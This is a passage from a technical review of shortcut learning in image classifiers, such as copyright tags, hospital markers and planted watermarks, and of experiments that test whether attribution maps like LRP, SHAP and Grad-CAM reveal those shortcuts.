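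In the photographs of sailboats, the Fisher vector model treated sails in front of the horizon as evidence against a boat, apparently because they interrupted the open water and the clean line above it. A person blocking the water also counted against a boat, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a picture of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector model labelled it "aeroplane". For the network, the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat.

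Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector model would do much worse on boats out of the water. That is very likely, but they didn't test it on a set of such pictures, and one picture of a shipwreck isn't enough to measure the drop in performance.

They did measure how much each model used the surroundings, class by class. With $m_{\text{out}}$ for the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box around the object and $m_{\text{in}}$ for the average inside it, the ratio is

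$$\mu = \frac{m_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{in}}}$$

The ratio compares averages per pixel, so a map with the same score everywhere gets 1 whatever the size of the box. The Fisher vector model's ratio was highest for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water and sky. The network had lower ratios for most classes. The boxes are rough, though, and one drawn around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky.

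For the horse class, the Fisher vector model and the neural network had similar average precisions, 80.5% and 81.6%. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing that about a fifth of its horse pictures came from the same horse-themed website and had such a tag.

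Lapuschkin and colleagues then painted out the tag. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

These edits measure reliance directly, so they are much better evidence of a shortcut than the map is. The map was useful for choosing what to edit. Clark and colleagues dispute that the case also supports LRP as a method, based on their watermark experiments.

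Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not.

### Wolves and snow

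An even more famous classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow. It is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to be bad. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

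Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a model with a known fault to show participants in a user study, and the wolf classifier worked well for that. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention the snow alongside the copyright tag as another example of a model learning an artefact. But the tag got into a public benchmark by accident, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose wolf photos with snow. Their classifier shows that a LIME map can display a strong shortcut, but not that ordinary training produces such shortcuts.

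### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on the background in medicine, where incidental features of an image can identify the hospital it came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

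The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% in the NIH ones, so a classifier that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would get an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network's AUC was 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. Much of the 0.931 must therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

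To check this, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
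| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network did on new X-rays from those hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, it did best after training on data with equal pneumonia rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to predict the disease.

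Zech and colleagues made the attribution maps for a separate network from the one that detected pneumonia. They had trained this network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. This shows one way to recognise a hospital, but not what the pneumonia network relied on.

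The classifier didn't need the token to recognize an NIH X-ray. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in the map's grid were each enough to identify one with at least 95% confidence. Differences in equipment or image processing could leave traces anywhere in an image, including the lungs. A pneumonia map that highlighted only the lungs would have looked reassuring, but the classifier could still have been relying on those traces.

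For COVID-19, the attribution maps came from the disease classifiers themselves. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used the same method as several published systems. Their 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from NIH, so any difference between the sources also distinguished positive X-rays from negative ones. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

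The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Almost any edit changes a network's output a little, but swapping random patches of the same size as a control had significantly less effect than swapping the markers.

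The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. Those networks did worse on outside data too. Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so if either correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network could rely on it and still do well on the outside data.

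A map would also struggle to show a shortcut that has no particular location, such as blur, which affects the whole X-ray, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test that doesn't use maps. It applies detectors for single image properties, and if one of them can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

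### From single maps to whole datasets

In all of these cases, someone had to look at the right map. Inspecting thousands of maps is tedious, and a shortcut that affects one picture in twenty is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every picture in a class and shrinks it to a grid of, say, 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The grouping comes from the eigenvalues of

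$$L = D - W$$

Take a list of numbers, one per map, that is constant within each group. If no links run between groups, multiplying the list by $L$ gives zero, because each map's own term cancels against those of its neighbours. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate groups. Real groups are rarely quite separate, so one looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (The experiments used a rescaled version of $L$.)

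For the Fisher vector model and the class "horse", this produced four groups. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. In the remaining two it was on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The model therefore had several ways of finding horses, which explains its average precision of 80%, since a tag on a fifth of the pictures could hardly account for that by itself.

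SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the network, whose maps had looked so good. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produced smooth blue bands at the top and bottom, and in one group of aeroplane maps the relevance was on those bands. Filling the strips with random noise instead sharply lowered the aeroplane score. Filling them with sky blue raised the score in pictures without aeroplanes.

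This result is instructive because the researchers had already inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the network's use of the bands. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had even listed "aeroplane" among the classes for which the network used the least context. That was a fair description of the average, because most of the relevance fell on the aeroplane. The network also used the bands, though it didn't depend mainly on them.

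To build Salient ImageNet, introduced in 2021, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi picked out the internal features of a trained network that contributed most to each class score. Human annotators saw the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active. They labelled the feature "core" if it was part of the object and "spurious" if it was background or a separate object. A single label covers many images, since the feature's heatmap marks the corresponding region in each. Other researchers can directly test a model's reliance on the spurious regions by adding noise to them and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. The labels are human judgements about what belongs to the object, so their accuracy depends on how well the annotators read the heatmaps.

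SpRAy has a weakness that the horse example already hints at. It compares maps by position, which is why a single tag made two groups, and a tag that could appear anywhere might make many small ones or none. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, group by name instead. A segmentation model outlines the parts of each picture and labels them "eyes", "mane" or "water". If $M_i$ is 1 on the pixels of part $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $A$ is the attribution map, the part gets its average attribution:

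$$\bar a_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}}$$

Ranking the parts by the size of this number gives a Segment Attribution Table for each picture, and averaging the ranks across pictures gives a table for the class.

Hinns and Martens tried the tables on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. One network was trained only on pictures of each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock, and a second was also trained on some pictures with other settings. The person ranked higher in the second network for all three actions, and rock and water generally ranked lower. But the person came first in only one of the six tables. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these networks, so one can't tell how much relying on the background reduced their accuracy.

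They do give accuracy figures for a second experiment, in which they trained networks to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They then compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark ranked second of 12 parts when 15% of the zebra training pictures had it, and first at 25%, although accuracy at 25% differed by only 3.6 percentage points between the two test sets. At 100%, the network relied only on the watermark, and its accuracy on pictures without it was 50%, the same as guessing.

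A table of attributions can flag a shortcut that barely affects accuracy. A high rank with a small drop in accuracy could also be a false alarm, but there are two reasons to doubt that here. The watermark ranked eleventh of 12 for the network that had never seen one in training, so the method doesn't simply highlight odd lettering. And a class score can change a lot without changing the answer, so accuracy can miss a shortcut's effect. Comparing the scores themselves would have settled whether this was a false alarm.

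In the same tables, the zebra's stripes ranked only fifth for the network trained without watermarks, behind the eyes, mane, body and head, even though stripes are the obvious feature to use for the task. Positive and negative attributions within a part cancel before the ranking, which may lower the rank of a large, varied part like the stripes. The method also depends on its list of part names, and nobody would have thought to include "repeated border pixels". In these experiments, the researchers chose twelve parts per animal, starting from ChatGPT's suggestions.

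### Models trained without class labels

Many classifiers now start from a network that has learned from pictures without class labels, and a shortcut in that network can spread to everything built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined four such networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version of it for medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match two altered crops of the same photograph.

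A network of this kind has no class score to explain. It turns each picture into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and two pictures count as similar if the product of their lists is large. Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of LRP, called BiLRP, that distributes this similarity over pairs of regions, one from each picture:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

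A pair of regions scores high if both contribute to the same entries $k$ of the lists.

PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text on them. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of each photograph, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three general-purpose networks responded to the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on top of each network. In one test, they added a logo to every truck picture. In the other, they kept only the fish pictures that had people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row shows a network of the same design that learned from labels.

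| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP, the one network whose maps highlighted the logo, lost much accuracy when every truck had one. After the researchers removed the internal features that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%, recovering nearly all of the loss.

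The fish result is less clear. CLIP's maps highlighted people too, particularly their faces, but it lost only 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.0 lost by the network trained with labels. The test is also weaker, since a fish in someone's hands may look different from one in the water for reasons unrelated to the person.

The same paper describes a simple detector of manufacturing defects that failed even though its maps fell largely on the actual defects. The detector compared each product photograph with pictures of flawless products. Its maps also showed some relevance scattered over the background, and splitting the relevance by fineness of detail as well as by position showed that this scattered part came mostly from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed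 rose from 4% to 26%. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), had found some reliance on irrelevant features in every detector it examined.

All four networks in the truck, fish and X-ray tests were versions of ResNet-50, a design that was several years old at the time and is much smaller than the vision-language models of 2026. The results show that training on captions can lead a network to favour text in the picture, but they are weak evidence of how strongly a current model does this.

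### How often maps find a shortcut

In the best of these cases, a map suggested a shortcut and a second test confirmed it. That is enough to establish that a particular model had a particular shortcut, though some second tests are better than others. Lapuschkin and colleagues also split the horse pictures by whether they contained a hurdle, and both models recognised more of the horses in the pictures that did. The pose could also explain this result, because a horse photographed head-on in mid-jump makes a tall, narrow shape, and both models did better on such shapes. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Painting out the hurdle, unlike splitting the pictures, could have separated its effect from that of the pose.

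Counting confirmed cases doesn't show how often attribution maps miss a shortcut or raise a false alarm. Suppose researchers examine 100 classifiers, 30 of which rely on the background. The maps highlight the background for 15 of those 30 and for 20 of the 70 that don't rely on it. The researchers test all 35, confirm that 15 rely on the background, and publish only those. Readers of the literature would see 15 suspicious maps, all confirmed, and couldn't tell that the method missed half of the shortcuts and that 20 of its 35 warnings were false.

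A similar selection probably affects the published literature, because researchers have nothing to report when a map shows nothing unusual. The aeroplane padding is a rare example of a missed shortcut that came to light, and it did so only because the same team re-examined the same network with a new tool. To count the shortcuts that maps fail to reveal, an experimenter has to know which shortcuts a classifier has before looking at its maps.

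## Experiments that plant a feature the model has to use

Nobody can judge whether an attribution map of an ordinary photograph is correct without already knowing what the classifier relies on. An experimenter could instead train a classifier on pictures with a planted feature, such as a watermark on every sailboat picture, and check whether the maps highlight it. This test works only if the classifier can't do well without the planted feature. Otherwise, the classifier might ignore the watermark and recognise the boats by their sails, and the experimenter would wrongly count a correct map of the sails as a failure.

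### Making the labels random

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to guarantee this. They weaken the link between the label and the original content of the picture, so that a classifier needs the planted feature to get a high score. For two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
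2. Add a mark according to the new label, for example a watermark on every picture whose new label is "sailboat".
3. Train a classifier on the result and measure its accuracy on new pictures prepared in the same way.

Suppose the classes are sailboats and motorboats, and $r$ is 0.8. A classifier that recognises boats perfectly but ignores the watermark will agree with 80% of the new labels. If $r$ is 0.2, it can get the same 80% by always giving the opposite answer. No classifier that ignores the mark can have an expected accuracy above

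$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

so any classifier that exceeds this must be using the mark. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips, and recognising boats doesn't help at all.

On a finite test set, a classifier could also exceed $p^*$ by luck. With $N$ test pictures, the probability that a classifier that ignores the mark reaches accuracy $p$ is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

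For 200 test pictures, $r = 0.5$ and 95% accuracy, this is the probability of at least 190 heads in 200 coin tosses, or about $1.5\times10^{-44}$. Luck matters more when $r$ is close to 1. At $r = 0.9$, a perfect boat recogniser that ignored the mark would reach 95% accuracy about 0.8% of the time.

The experimenter also has to decide where a correct map should put its attribution. Let $q(m_l, x)$ be picture $x$ after the experimenter has applied mark $m_l$. The effective region of the mark is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the marks in the experiment:

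$$\phi_l(x) = \{\,i : [q(m_l,x)]_i \neq x_i\,\}, \qquad \phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

The test has to use the union because a classifier can rely on the absence of a mark. If sailboat pictures have a watermark along the top edge and motorboat pictures have one along the bottom edge, a classifier could use only the top edge and answer "motorboat" whenever it is empty. A faithful map for a motorboat picture would highlight the empty top edge, and a test that accepted only the bottom edge would wrongly count this as an error. For the same reason, if a watermark can land anywhere in a rectangle, the whole rectangle belongs to the region.

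A map's score is the share of its total absolute attribution that falls inside the joint effective region. When $r$ is 0.5 and the classifier is nearly perfect, Zhou and colleagues expect this share to be close to 100%.

This standard is a little too strict for some marks. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy, but these pixels could still act as suppressors. If the mark is a darkened centre, for example, a classifier may do better by comparing the centre with its surroundings, because a photograph of a black bird also has a dark centre. A faithful map would then highlight some of the surroundings. This objection is much weaker for a watermark, which is recognisable without its surroundings.

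### How five methods did on pictures of birds

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of eight bird species. The species formed four pairs that classifiers easily confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. The marks they added to photographs imitated accidents that might happen when people assemble a dataset: blurring around the edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise, and a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits.

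They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on one pair of species and one kind of mark. They set $r$ to 0.5 and marked only the pictures with the positive label. Seventy percent of the networks scored above 95% accuracy, so these networks must have relied on the mark. The researchers made maps for each of them with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging a share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map with the same score everywhere would have got 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between that and a perfect map. MIT News reported in *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* that most methods barely matched a random baseline and some did worse in some cases.

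SHAP's results also varied a lot with the kind of mark. Someone who tested it only on watermarks would overrate it, since real shortcuts can also involve brightness, blur or noise.

A map should highlight the mark more as a network comes to depend on it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by making maps at intermediate stages of training, while accuracy on the new labels was still rising. For watermarks, the share of SHAP's attribution that fell on the mark rose fairly steadily. For the other combinations of method and mark, the rise was slight or erratic.

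They then trained another 100 networks to test whether the mark's visibility mattered. The watermark's lettering was 7 to 15 pixels high, in pictures 224 pixels wide, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share. The other combinations showed no consistent trend, but their shares were not high to begin with. The SHAP result makes it less useful for finding shortcuts, because a person can see a large watermark without a map and needs help mainly with small ones.

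A third experiment gave the networks a choice by raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As $r$ rises, the birds themselves predict more of the labels, so a network can rely on both the birds and the mark. To decide how much attribution the mark should then get, Zhou and colleagues split the accuracy between mark $M$ and original picture $O$ with the Shapley value. If $a(\cdot)$ is the accuracy available from a set of features, the mark's part is

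$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

For a nearly perfect network, $a(M)$ and $a(M\cup O)$ are about 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. Dividing the mark's Shapley value by the total of 0.5 gives it a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. The input gradient also followed the predicted range, but only in pictures with the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other marks, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

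The result at $r = 0.5$ is better evidence than this one. The accuracy $a(M)$ in the formula depends on how well the mark predicts the label, even if the network doesn't use the mark. At $r = 1$, the formula would assign the mark at least half of the attribution even for a network that recognised only the birds. A map outside the predicted range could therefore be faithful.

Zhou and colleagues also considered features that carry no information about the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen pictures. A network that relied on the border would make more errors, so the border's share of the attribution should fall towards zero as accuracy rises. They tested this on attention weights in text classifiers. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed the articles in one half of each review to "a" or "the" according to the label, and those in the other half to "a" or "the" at random.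 All the classifiers were more than 97% accurate. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones received 12.6%, so the attention weights did not show which half the classifier was using.

In the bird networks with random labels, any attribution on the bird was probably a false positive, unless the network used the bird as a suppressor. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how much of the attribution outside the region fell on birds. But they show that a large part of a map's attribution can fall on content that cannot predict the label, and that a reader can't tell this from the map. Before a method is used on a real classifier, they recommend testing whether it finds a known feature in a classifier trained so that it must use that feature.

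### Earlier tests with pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

Two earlier studies planted features without changing the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, making 100,000 pictures in total. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 10.

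| Network | Whole picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1 | 9.7 | 93.1 |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0 | 95.5 | 9.8 |

The BAM benchmark requires only that a map give the object more attribution in the network that classifies objects than in the one that classifies scenes, not that the object get any particular share. Of the attribution maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, showed the edges of a pasted dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered to the classification.

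BAM also includes a direct test for false alarms. Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels slightly until the network's output was nearly the same with the dog as without it. In one example, the output changed by 0.2 out of a total size of 31.9, though the dog was still plainly visible. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave that part of the picture considerably more attribution after the dog was added in more than 80% of the examples. The input gradient and Grad-CAM did better. Yang and Kim suggest that methods that multiply by the pixel values tend to highlight whatever stands out in the picture.

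The researchers searched for dogs that had no effect on the output, so the 80% figure isn't the false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs. An unchanged output also doesn't quite prove that the network ignored the dog, because the dog could have supplied as much evidence as the scenery it covered. Still, the test shows that a map can highlight a recognisable object even when adding that object didn't change the answer.

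In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted whole backgrounds by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared its attribution maps with an ideal map that put all the attribution on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

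Adebayo and colleagues also tried a second ideal map, which weighted the background by each method's own attributions for a picture of the background alone. Against this map, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two that had previously scored lowest scored highest. They concluded that the maps identify the planted background. But the second comparison mainly shows that a method gives the background similar attributions with and without an animal in front of it. A method could do this and still be wrong about what the network relies on.

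Zhou and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. The 97% accuracy shows that the background is enough for the network to answer correctly, but the animal may also be enough, like the sail in a classifier whose score is max(sail, water). A map that highlights the animal could then be faithful and still fail the test. Cutting the animal out of the ideal map causes another problem, because a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole still shows the dog's outline.

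*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the 2020 design and has the same problem. In one of its examples, Integrated Gradients highlighted both the object and the sky, while a smoothed and squared version highlighted the sky. The paper favours the smoothed version for finding shortcuts. But if the network had also learned to recognise the object, the map that highlighted both could be more faithful.

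The objection is weaker against BAM. Zhou and colleagues point out that a scene classifier could ignore a pasted dog even when the dog predicts the scene, but Yang and Kim had checked this. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests during training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so the network was relying on it to some extent. Zhou and colleagues reply that a network may fail on altered pictures just because they are unlike its training data. This is a fair concern about scenes filled in with grey, but a bamboo forest without a dog is an ordinary photograph.

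### A digit that can appear in two places

All of these tests assume that the experimenter knows which part of the picture should receive the attribution. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which that part seems obvious. Each picture consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every picture, so it carries no information about the class.

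Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their answers. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues called this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one picture also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other pictures. To test the idea, they trained networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top, and the gradients of those networks highlighted only the digit.

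A simplified case shows how leakage can arise. Let each picture be a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify every picture correctly by adding up the places where the label could be:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, wherever the label is. If the third number is the nonzero one, the gradient gives it no more importance than the other four.

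Shah and colleagues proved a more general version, in which each number becomes a block of pixels with a little noise. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Under certain conditions, training such a network leads to a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps even its least certain training example as far as possible from a wrong answer. They showed that one such classifier has gradients of equal size on all the blocks where the signal could be, and zero gradients on the others. In an experiment on the ten-number version, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

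The theorem covers only the plain gradient. In the ten-number example, occlusion would give the right answer, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. But on BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues also found leakage in Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. In some pictures, LRP highlighted only the null block.

Whether this is an error depends on what the reader expects from the map. Both blocks belong to the joint effective region as Zhou and colleagues define it, since the digit could appear in either. A map that highlights the null block would therefore pass their test. The gradient correctly indicates that changing the null block, for example by drawing a digit over the pattern, could affect the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this makes sense in hindsight, but they consider it misleading, because people use these maps to find out which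 parts of a given picture led to the answer. Someone who saw the null block highlighted would probably conclude that the network was relying on the square pattern. In a sailboat photo, the map might highlight an empty patch of sky where other pictures have a sail.

Leakage largely disappeared after adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with small changes chosen to make it fail. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left out the null block. The ten-number example suggests why. Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35, and the label is +1. Lowering all of the first five numbers by 0.35 turns the sum from 1 into

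$$1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$$

so the network that adds them up gives the wrong answer. A safer network has a separate unit for each place, which responds only when its own number is larger than about one third in size. In an unaltered picture, the zeros leave their units switched off, and the only unit that responds is the one at the label's position. Only that position gets a gradient.

Shah and colleagues proved that this second network has the right gradients. They only conjecture that adversarial training produces it, although the weights of networks they trained were consistent with this. Using a removal test called DiffROAR, they also found that adversarially trained networks had better gradients on ordinary photo collections. But these networks were less accurate than standard networks on unaltered pictures and rely on their inputs differently, so a clean map from one of them is weak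 evidence about a standard network trained on the same pictures.

### When the missing feature explains the answer

The networks in Zhou and colleagues' watermark experiments relied on the watermark whether or not a picture had one, since its absence meant that the label was negative. Yet the maps highlighted a watermark better than the empty place where one could have been. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detected watermarks and defaulted to "negative" when they detected none. Methods that grey out parts of the picture, such as LIME, are further limited because they can measure the effect of removing a watermark but not of adding one.

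Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example in which an attribution map would mislead someone investigating an error. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures with sheep. The test pictures had no red squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them "cow". Their Grad-CAM map for one of these errors mainly highlighted the sheep. Anyone who saw only the map would probably conclude that the network had used the animal and confused two similar species.

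Bacha and George therefore made maps of the training pictures instead. Their method, training feature attribution, starts from the direction in which each picture would push the network's weights $\theta$ during training. This direction comes from the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures the network's error on the picture. The similarity between a training picture and a test picture is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

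$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big)$$

A training step that reduces the error on one picture also tends to reduce the error on the other if $S$ is close to 1, and to increase it if $S$ is negative. The map shows how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel of the training picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

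To check that these maps pick out the right pixels, Bacha and George kept only the top 10% of pixels in a training picture, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, this reduced the loss on the test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was no longer clear when they kept 70%.

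In another experiment, they put a coloured patch on a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. The larger the share, the more often the network classified a ship with a patch as a dog, and the more the training maps highlighted the patch. This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut, but an ordinary attribution map might have shown it too, because the patch was present in the ships they tested. Their evidence for the harder case, in which the patch is missing from the test picture, is still the sheep example.

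A gradient can be large at an empty spot, as it was in the null block of BlockMNIST, so Bacha and George go too far when they write that a missing patch is invisible to any method that examines only the test picture. The leakage that made the BlockMNIST maps misleading could have drawn attention to the empty corner here, though a reader would still have had to guess what belonged there.

Adding a red square to the test picture and checking whether the answer changes to "sheep" would show, without any map, whether the classifier relies on the square, but only someone who already suspects the square would think to try this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) similarly argues that the 2020 tests depend on the experimenter knowing the shortcut in advance, while the harder task in practice is to identify one that nobody expected.

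## Experiments that compare models with and without a shortcut

A map that highlights a watermark is evidence that a model relies on it only if the same method doesn't highlight the watermark for a model that ignores it. To test this, researchers use a model that ignores the watermark as a control and make maps of the same picture for both models. Features that appear in both maps may come from the picture or the attribution method, and only the differences can come from what the models have learned.

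### Networks with random weights

The simplest control is a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

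The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation hardly changed in the first, even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. An edge detector would also outline a sailboat, and a viewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that the classifier had found the boat.

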